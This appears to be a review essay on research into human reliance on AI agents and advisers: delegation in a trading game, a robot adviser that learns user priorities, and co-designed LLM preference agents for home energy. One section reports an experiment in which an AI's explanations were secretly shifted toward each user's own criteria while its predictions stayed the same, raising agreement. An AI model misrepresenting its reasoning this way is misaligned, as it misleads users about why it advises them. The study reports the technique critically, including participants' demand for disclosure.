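The remaining 21% said they would prefer no AI. Many of those who preferred the adviser mentioned how well it worked, and one liked still having "full control". Preferences differed much more than actual use did. Only 19% wanted the delegate for future games, but 65% had let it make at least one offer. People who trusted AI more before the experiment used it more, but the correlation was only about 0.25, close to the figure for the dermatologists.

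The evidence that the delegate produced the best results is weaker than the evidence about preferences. The delegate's effect on the group score was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correction for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10). In addition, the scores without AI came from an earlier experiment with different people.

The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Human groups scored 0.537 without AI, and groups made up entirely of AI agents scored 0.595 in simulations. Groups with access to the delegate scored an estimated 0.62 or so, even though people delegated only about half of their offers and a quarter of their replies. Mixed groups may really do better than either humans or AI alone, but some of the difference could easily be chance.

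### Whether people spoiled the advice

Zhu and colleagues blame the adviser's poor results on a "human filter": people ignored the AI's good suggestions or weakened them. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they submitted it unchanged 71% of the time, so roughly 39% of all offers in those games were exactly what the AI had suggested. By comparison, the delegate made 49% of the offers in its games. When people changed an offer, they reduced it by only about half a chip on average, while a typical AI-assisted trade involved 12 or 13 chips.

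People followed the coach less. They used it for 43% of their offers, but only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing its comments, and they kept their first decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time. Counting how often people consult an AI would therefore greatly overstate how much they rely on it.

Rejected advice doesn't seem to explain most of the difference between the adviser and the delegate. Accepted trades that began with the AI's help were about as common in both kinds of game and created about the same value, at 3.20 and 3.29 per trade. The difference was bigger for trades that people proposed without help, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games, where they were also more common. Multiplying these values by the numbers of trades shows that almost nine tenths of the delegate's advantage came from the trades people proposed without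 help.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the trading for everyone. Alternatively, people may have kept the turns on which they saw a good trade and delegated the rest. They could do much the same with the adviser, but they had less time. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, and players then had to read the suggestion and decide what to do with it.

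Preferring the adviser wasn't clearly a mistake for the individual player either. In the delegate games, people who never delegated an offer gained slightly more than those who did (0.218 compared with 0.201). Better players may have been less likely to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating reduced anyone's gains. But participants didn't learn from the instructions that the AI was better at the game than most people, and with the adviser they could look at its offers before trusting it with their chips.

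As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest a delegate that waits briefly before each trade so the user can cancel it. A little control may be enough, as it was in the test-score experiments. But a user who feels obliged to check every trade would again be doing most of the work.

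## Advice fitted to users who did not train the system

A booking agent could learn from the flights a traveller accepts and cancels without telling them. Its suggestions would then suit the traveller better, though they had never tried to teach it. If people trust and follow such an agent more, it can't be because they set out to shape it. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with a robot adviser that could learn people's priorities from their choices. The researchers didn't tell participants which version of the adviser they were using.

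### A search mission with two goals

Twenty-four students guided a soldier through 40 buildings in a simulated town, 23 of which contained a threat. Before each building, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and the adviser recommended either sending an armoured robot for protection or going straight in. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds of a 25-minute mission. The soldier lost 5 points of health when meeting a threat without it. Participants always made the final decision, so they had full outcome control.

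Protecting health takes time, so the best advice depends on how much a person cares about each. Every student played three missions, each with a different adviser. The non-learner assumed the student shared its priorities. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's trust and choices, but based its advice on its own priorities. The adaptive learner based its advice on the student's priorities.

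### How the adviser estimated priorities

The software gives each person a weight w for health and 1 − w for time. It assumes that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decide for themselves. If p is the chance that they would pick the recommended option on their own, then

P(follow the advice) = t + (1 − t) × p

P(reject the advice) = (1 − t) × (1 − p)

The adviser starts with a probability for every possible weight w. After each choice the user makes, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that weight would have made that choice, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It uses the average of w under these probabilities as its estimate.

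Suppose half of people are cautious, with w = 0.8, and half are balanced, with w = 0.5. In the researchers' simulations, an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. At a building with a 50% chance of a threat, a cautious person's average penalty for going straight in is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 points, while the penalty for using the armoured robot is 0.2 × 10 = 2. With that gap of 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a cautious person would choose the armoured robot unprompted. For a balanced person, the penalties are 2.5 and 5, and the chance is 8%.

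If the adviser recommends going straight in and the person sends the armoured robot anyway, the probability that this person is cautious rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.08), or about 92%. If the adviser recommends the armoured robot and the person agrees, the probability rises to only 64% when trust is 0.5, and to 52% when trust is 0.9, because someone who trusts the adviser that much would probably have agreed whether or not they were cautious. Similarly, an agent would learn very little from a traveller who accepts every booking.

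### More agreement, but perhaps not more reliance

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by the same four researchers, reports this experiment and another with 30 students. The learning advisers in the 24-person experiment started by treating all weights as equally likely. Those in the 30-person experiment started with an estimate based on earlier participants, who mostly put health first.

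| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No prior estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it, from 1 to 7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| **Good prior estimate (30 people)** | | | |
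| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 37 | 34 | 39 |
| Performance | 61 | 60 | 56 |

When the learner had no prior estimate, adapting to people raised their trust by about half and lowered their workload. They were also less frustrated and thought they had done better. Their measured performance didn't improve significantly, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest gain. The performance score weighted the health and time remaining by the priorities each student stated before the mission, so the adaptive learner was optimizing almost exactly what the score measured.

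Most of the rise in agreement from 28 to 36 choices probably doesn't reflect greater reliance. Bhat and colleagues think that students acted much the same way with all three advisers, because the drone's estimate usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. If so, the adaptive learner mostly learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Students didn't commit to a choice before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how often it changed their minds.

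An adviser that agrees with people also has fewer opportunities to influence them. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people decided who should receive a kidney, with advice from an AI whose values were either similar to theirs or different. The AI with different values had a larger overall effect on decisions, but when the AI disagreed with people, they were more likely to change their minds if its values were similar to theirs.

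These findings are compatible, possibly because a dissimilar adviser disagrees more often, as *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) hypothesizes. Suppose a similar AI disagrees with someone on 10 of 100 decisions and persuades them in 40% of those cases, while a dissimilar AI disagrees on 40 and persuades them in 20%. The similar AI changes four decisions and the dissimilar one changes eight. A well-fitted agent could therefore be more persuasive in each disagreement and still change fewer of its user's decisions.

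### When adapting makes no difference

When the prior estimate was good, adapting had no significant effect on trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. The researchers suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner less predictable.

Even the non-learner, which never adjusted to anyone, had an average trust rating of 0.73 in this experiment, compared with 0.42 in the other. Presumably its fixed priorities were also closer to those of a typical student. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but they seem to have trusted an agent with good defaults at least as much as one that started with poor defaults and adapted to each person. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that most of the benefit of preference training in chatbots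 came from tastes that people share.

The value of fitting advice to a user's priorities also depends on the risk. With the costs used in the simulations, a person should want the armoured robot when w, the weight they put on health, is greater than 1 / (1 + q), where q is the chance of a threat. This threshold is 0.77 at q = 0.3 and 0.59 at q = 0.7. When threats are unlikely, people with quite different priorities should make the same choice, so an adviser with the wrong priorities can still give the right advice. In the simulations, mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly when threats were common. The experiments with students didn't include a low-risk mission, so they didn't test this.

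A perfect match could even lower trust, because the simulated people judged advice by how it turned out. A very cautious adviser recommends the armoured robot even at buildings with a 30% chance of a threat, where the precaution wastes time seven times in ten. A very cautious person would have made the same choice, but in the simulation still lost trust in the adviser when there was no threat.

### Advice that seems to fit

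People may also be poor judges of whether advice fits them. In a Georgia Tech study, *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks* (Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024), 60 people answered three questions about how they would play the board game Risk. Software used the answers to recommend one or more of eight strategies. People who felt the recommendations matched their preferences rated the system as more intelligent and easier to use.

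This is only a correlation. The researchers varied the number and variety of recommended strategies, but that had no significant effect on how well people felt the recommendations matched them. People who were impressed by the system may have given it more credit for understanding them. Participants also didn't have to play a recommended strategy, so the study didn't measure reliance.

The preparatory work is another reason for caution. In one pilot, three people rated a strategy chosen to contradict their answers at 5.4 out of 7 for fit, not far below the 6.3 they gave the matching one. The team then changed the procedure, including by having people explain their answers first, and 15 others rated the contradictory strategy at 3.9 and the matching one at 5.2. On average they could tell the two apart, but they still rated the contradictory strategy close to the middle of the scale.

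### Explanations that match the user's reasoning

A system can seem to fit its user better without changing its advice. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) kept an AI's predictions the same and changed only the reasons it gave. The experiment had 167 participants and three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date.

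Participants first made decisions without the AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to different factors. In the main part, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and then made a final decision. The explanation showed a blend of the two sets of weights:

weight shown = α × user's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

The explanation reflected the AI's own criteria at α = 0 and the user's at α = 1. Each person made 50 decisions, ten at each of five levels of α, and didn't know about the adjustment.

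Suppose the AI predicts whether a couple will have a second date, giving looks a weight of 0.6 and shared interests 0.2, while the user gives looks 0.1 and shared interests 0.7. At α = 0.75, the explanation would show 0.225 for looks and 0.575 for shared interests. The prediction would appear to the user to be based mostly on shared interests, although the AI had relied mostly on looks.

These altered explanations led participants to agree with the AI more often. In the income task, agreement rose significantly when α was 0.75 or higher, and in the dating task it rose even at 0.25. Because α was randomised and the predictions were the same, better advice can't explain the increase. The increase is therefore stronger evidence of reliance than the agreement in the robot experiment. The altered explanations also made participants more alike in how susceptible they were to the AI's influence.

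The reoffending task is another case of trust rising without reliance. Matching the explanations to the user raised trust and satisfaction but didn't significantly change agreement with the AI. People apparently thought better of the AI but stayed cautious about a serious decision.

The researchers then told participants about the adjustment and asked for their views. For the reoffending task, 71.8% objected to the adjustment, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said disclosure should be mandatory. Participants were more accepting in the dating task but still wanted disclosure. This matters for preference-trained agents because one that knows a traveller's favourite airline could pick a flight for its price and then justify the choice by naming the airline.

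Fitting explanations to people can also help them notice an AI's errors. *Selective Explanations* (Lai and colleagues, 2023) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. Software greyed out highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to". When the relevance judgments came from earlier participants, over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%, and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. The improvement appeared with randomly chosen reviews but not with a fixed set of 20.

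The greyed-out words remained visible, so people could see when the AI had relied on something silly. Yang and colleagues' explanations presented the user's criteria and hid the AI's. Pleasing users can also conflict with helping them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found that people made fewer mistakes when a system chose explanations based on both their preferences and their performance than when it considered preferences alone.

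### Separating fit from control

When a user trains an agent, its advice usually fits them better, and they also know that they shaped it. Either could make them rely on the advice more. If the better fit is the main reason, designers can have the agent learn from the user's ordinary bookings, with the user's knowledge, instead of asking them to label examples. If the main reason is the feeling of control, people may accept bad advice from an agent they have trained badly.

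The film-review experiments in *Selective Explanations* show how hard it is to tell these apart. In the first, with 118 people, those whose explanations were based on their own judgments about which words mattered found the AI more useful than those who saw ordinary explanations. In the second, with 161 people, the judgments came from others, and the explanations didn't make the AI seem more useful. The researchers attribute the difference to having control. But the explanations in the first experiment were also personalised, and giving input let people practise the task. Most people probably agree about which words matter in a film review, so personal fit probably explains little of the difference, but the experiments can't rule it out.

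A cleaner experiment would have everyone choose between the same flights. The researchers would tell half of the participants that their choices were training an agent, and the other half that their choices were for an unrelated survey. In each half, some people would get an agent trained on their own choices and others would get one trained on a stranger's. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of how well the agent fits a user's preferences from the effect of the user believing they trained it.

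Suppose people accept 30% of recommendations that differ from their first choice when the advice is not fitted to them and they do not hold this belief, 40% with fit alone, 35% with the belief alone and 45% with both. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would find a 15-point increase and might attribute all of it to control, although 10 of those points came from fit.

All four groups would also need to see some of the same recommendations. Otherwise, the well-fitted agents would disagree with people less often and about different flights, so the groups' switch rates wouldn't be comparable. A fifth group, whose agent had learned from many travellers' pooled choices, would show whether personal fit improves on a good default. An agent trained on one stranger's choices may be a poor default, and the robot experiments suggest that adapting to people looks most impressive when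 the alternative is bad.

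## People who helped build their own preference agent

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), twelve people in the UK each helped to write and test an agent that would represent them on home energy, for example by choosing a tariff or deciding when to run appliances. Unlike the students with the robot adviser, they knew the agent was being adapted to them. Most became convinced that it represented them well, although its answers to new questions often differed from theirs.

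### From a survey to an agent

Participants first filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a five-part description addressed to that person. A fictional example in the paper describes a man who sets his thermostat to about 19 °C, likes to make his own decisions and is "relatively calm and stable".

In an online interview of up to an hour, each participant went through their description with Fell, correcting and adding to it. They then answered up to three test questions. One was whether suppliers should be allowed to offer a tariff that takes a third off the annual bill but doesn't supply enough power for a cooker or kettle between 4 and 7 p.m. on winter weekdays.

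GPT-5 answered the same question using the description, and the participant compared the two answers. If they differed a lot, GPT-5 revised the description based on what the participant had said and, if there was time, answered again. The resulting agent was a written prompt that its user could read and edit, which gave the user a fair amount of process control.

In a later survey, participants answered questions about five new scenarios. The agents answered the same questions separately, and participants didn't see how the two sets of answers compared.

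### What participants put right

In the interviews, participants raised facts that the survey had missed. One said that an agent unaware of their health condition might suggest turning the heating down, which "could be a problem". Another wanted the agent to know that everything they did was for their family. A third would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows", a preference that energy questionnaires are unlikely to cover.

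Participants also toned down compliments. Told that they were environmentally responsible, one replied that "whether I really am is another matter".

The clearest errors concerned a social tariff, which is a discounted energy price for households on certain benefits. In two interviews, the agent supported one and the participant didn't. The agents seem to have assumed that anyone who values fairness would support it. Nobody could have found this mistake from the survey answers alone, but the participants saw it immediately. It was harder to fix, because the agents kept supporting a social tariff until their descriptions specifically said that the person preferred other ways of helping people with their bills.

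That fix later caused a new problem. One new scenario offered households on benefits a price cap 20% below the usual one if they let their supplier partly control their heating. The user was neutral about the plan, but an agent with the corrected description opposed it, citing the preference for other kinds of help. GPT-5 had turned one opinion into a general rule, much as models in other experiments relied on the wrong feature of a user's choices.

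### Answers to new questions

In the later survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Fell had classed four participants' interview comments as mixed or critical, so at least two of those four later gave the agent the highest rating.

On the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their user every time and others almost never did. Because only five answers per person could be compared, chance alone could produce this range. If every agent had a 60% chance of matching its user on each question, a group of 12 would have about a 62% chance of including at least one perfect score and about a 66% chance of including at least one agent with no more than one match. The agents may therefore have been about equally good for everybody.

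The agents were generally more decisive than the participants. Participants sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but the agents never did, and they gave "strong" answers more often. They were also decisive in the interviews, even though they were instructed to include the person's hesitations there. One participant had a "50/50 grey area view" of the restricted tariff, but their agent said it should be allowed as long as the terms were clear.

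The agents resembled one another much more than the people did. In one scenario, a school offered cheap solar power over the summer and asked buyers to accept a smaller discount to help fund its activities. People's requests varied widely between 0 and 10 pence per unit, while the agents' requests clustered around the middle of that range.

Some of the worst mismatches came from a proposal to slow electric-car charging by 25% for everyone when wind and solar output was likely to be low for a week or more. A charge that normally takes six hours would take eight. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. The opponents worried about not having a car when they needed one, perhaps urgently, while the agents' explanations focused on the benefits for the grid.

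The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had no personal information about them and tended to cite the user's "core values" instead. None of the participants is listed as having an electric car, so they had little experience to draw on either, but when they imagined owning one, they thought of situations in their own lives.

Agents matched people best on questions where most people agreed with each other, such as whether households should be able to pay to avoid emergency blackouts. As with the easy lottery questions, an agent can do well on these without any information about its user.

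### Whether more information would help

Twelve people are too few to establish how uniform such agents usually are. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 1,784 people and no co-design. They prompted a model with each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in new studies. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 measures.

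| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, for comparison | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here depends on the distance between the two answers, so being one point off on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. By this measure, the 500 answers were barely more useful than details such as the person's age, income and politics. They helped more with ranking people, such as predicting who would support a policy more than others, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older model used for these figures.

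No agent could match people perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data Peng and colleagues built on, people who answered the same questions again matched their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Some of the mismatches in Fell's study must have the same cause, especially since few people have firm views on energy tariffs.

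Some uniformity is also reasonable, because an agent that knows almost nothing about someone's views on car charging should guess close to the average answer. When predictions correlate with people's answers at only 0.20, the predictions with the smallest squared errors vary just a fifth as much as the answers do. But such an agent should also be unsure, whereas Fell's agents tended to give strong answers.

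Fell suggests that richer data might improve the agents, and most participants were willing to share more, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes to descriptions made simulated people more alike, and that simple descriptions predicted responses to things like adverts and emails better than detailed ones did. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls this loss of differences between simulated people "persona collapse", and found that training models specifically to play personas didn't undo it. The facts participants added in the interviews may be more useful than extra survey answers, because participants chose facts they thought would affect their decisions, but Fell didn't test this separately.

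### Why people may have been too confident

Fell calls co-design an "overtrust engine", meaning that letting people test and correct an agent also gives them reasons to trust it more than they should.

One reason is that people mostly see the agent succeed on questions they have already helped it with. An agent that would match its user on 60% of new questions has only a 22% chance of getting three test questions right at the first attempt. After a few corrections, the user has probably seen it give a good answer to all three, but nothing in the interview shows how it will do on a fourth. The corrections can also be impressive. One participant was struck by "how much better" an answer became after a change to the description.

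Developers could reduce this problem by showing users how often the agent was right before any corrections. That score would still be rough after three questions, but it would be a fairer estimate of how well the agent will do on the next one.

Another possible reason is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Bertram Forer (1949) describes demonstrating it on a class of 39 students. The students took a personality test, and a week later each received a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the statements came from an astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Only five students rated the sketch below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

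*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed experiments and found that people accept generic personality profiles more readily when the profiles are flattering and supposedly written for them. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with AI. Its 238 participants received made-up predictions about how they would invest and generally found them convincing. Those who got positive predictions rated them 1.19 points more valid on a seven-point scale than those who got negative ones.

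Fell's descriptions were mostly positive, and participants could see that the descriptions drew on their own answers. But they contained details that wouldn't fit most people, and participants objected to some of the compliments. The Barnum effect may explain more about how participants judged the agents' answers, which often appealed to principles few people would reject, such as choice and transparency. In one scenario, a participant opposed remote control of heating because a sick child might not be able to get warm. The agent supported it, but wanted "strong transparency and safeguards". The participant might have found that explanation sympathetic even though the agent had voted the other way.

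Sounding like the user may also be misleading. Fell's instructions told the agents to use the person's vocabulary and way of speaking. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) found that imitating its owner's voice didn't help an AI twin predict how the owner would rate someone after a conversation.

The same paper recommends comparing how well an agent predicts its own user with how well it predicts other people. Fell could do this with the existing answers by scoring each participant against the other 11 agents. If those agents matched participants as well as their own agents did, the personal descriptions added nothing on these questions. Users could do something similar by asking whether a description would fit most people. Dickson and Kelly report that people can often tell that a profile is accurate without being unique to them, but mainly when researchers ask about accuracy and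 uniqueness separately.

Participants may also have rated the agents highly because they had put work into them, a tendency psychologists call the IKEA effect. They also couldn't see how alike the agents were. An agent that supports slower car charging seems sensible on its own. But if a government consulted 10,000 such agents, it might find overwhelming support for a proposal that divides the public, and no individual user would notice anything odd. Most of Fell's participants were comfortable with governments using their agents to test energy policies.

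### When the person moves toward the agent

An agent and its user can also come to agree because the user changes their mind. Several participants thought the agent's answer was better than their own, and some adopted it. One had objected to automatic control of appliances. After reading the agent's answer, they realised they objected only to control by somebody else and would be happy to use smart controls themselves.

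That seems like a real improvement, since the agent helped them work out what they wanted. A more doubtful case is a participant who wanted the social tariff to be cheaper at certain times of day, partly because this might discourage people from sitting and watching television all day. The agent mentioned that some households would struggle to change when they used electricity, and the participant then said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have persuaded them, or they may have preferred the kinder answer once they saw it.

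People can be quick to accept an answer as their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. In a fifth of cases, the next page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. However, Wu's participants couldn't see both answers when they wrote their explanations, so many may have forgotten which one they had chosen, whereas Fell's participants knew which answer was theirs.

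If the agent is an adviser, it's fine for a good argument to change the user's mind. Changing the user's mind is more of a problem if the agent speaks for the user in research or a public consultation, because some of the opinions it reports may have come from the model. Researchers could at least check whether the new opinion lasted by asking people the same question again a few weeks later, without showing them the agent's answer.

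### Whether participation was the cause

According to Fell's subtitle, participation "may drive overtrust", and the study can't support a stronger claim. Every participant helped build their agent, so there was no comparison group. Almost all liked the description before correcting anything, which suggests that much of their approval came from GPT-5's writing. They were also volunteers discussing the agent with the researcher who had made it, so they may have wanted to be polite.

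The study shows that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them on new questions. It only suggests that helping to build the agent made them more satisfied, or that their satisfaction would lead them to rely on it too much. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the agent's advice or let it act for them. When Fell first asked about being represented by an agent, they all wanted one that would advise them and act only with explicit permission. But that caution might fade, since one attraction of having an agent was not having to deal with energy tariffs themselves.

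Participation could also raise trust by making the agent more accurate. Suppose people who helped build an agent expect it to match their answers on nine of ten new questions, and it matches on seven. Others, who only read the original description, expect seven matches and get five. The builders trust their agent more, but both groups overestimate by two, so participation hasn't made the builders more overconfident. Fell didn't ask participants to predict a score like this or test the original descriptions on the new scenarios, so it's unclear whether the interviews made the agents better.

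One safeguard Fell proposes would be useful either way. It would let an agent act only on the kinds of decision where tests have shown that it makes the same choices as its user. Under that rule, these agents could have helped with some tariffs, but they would have had to ask their users before agreeing to slower car charging.
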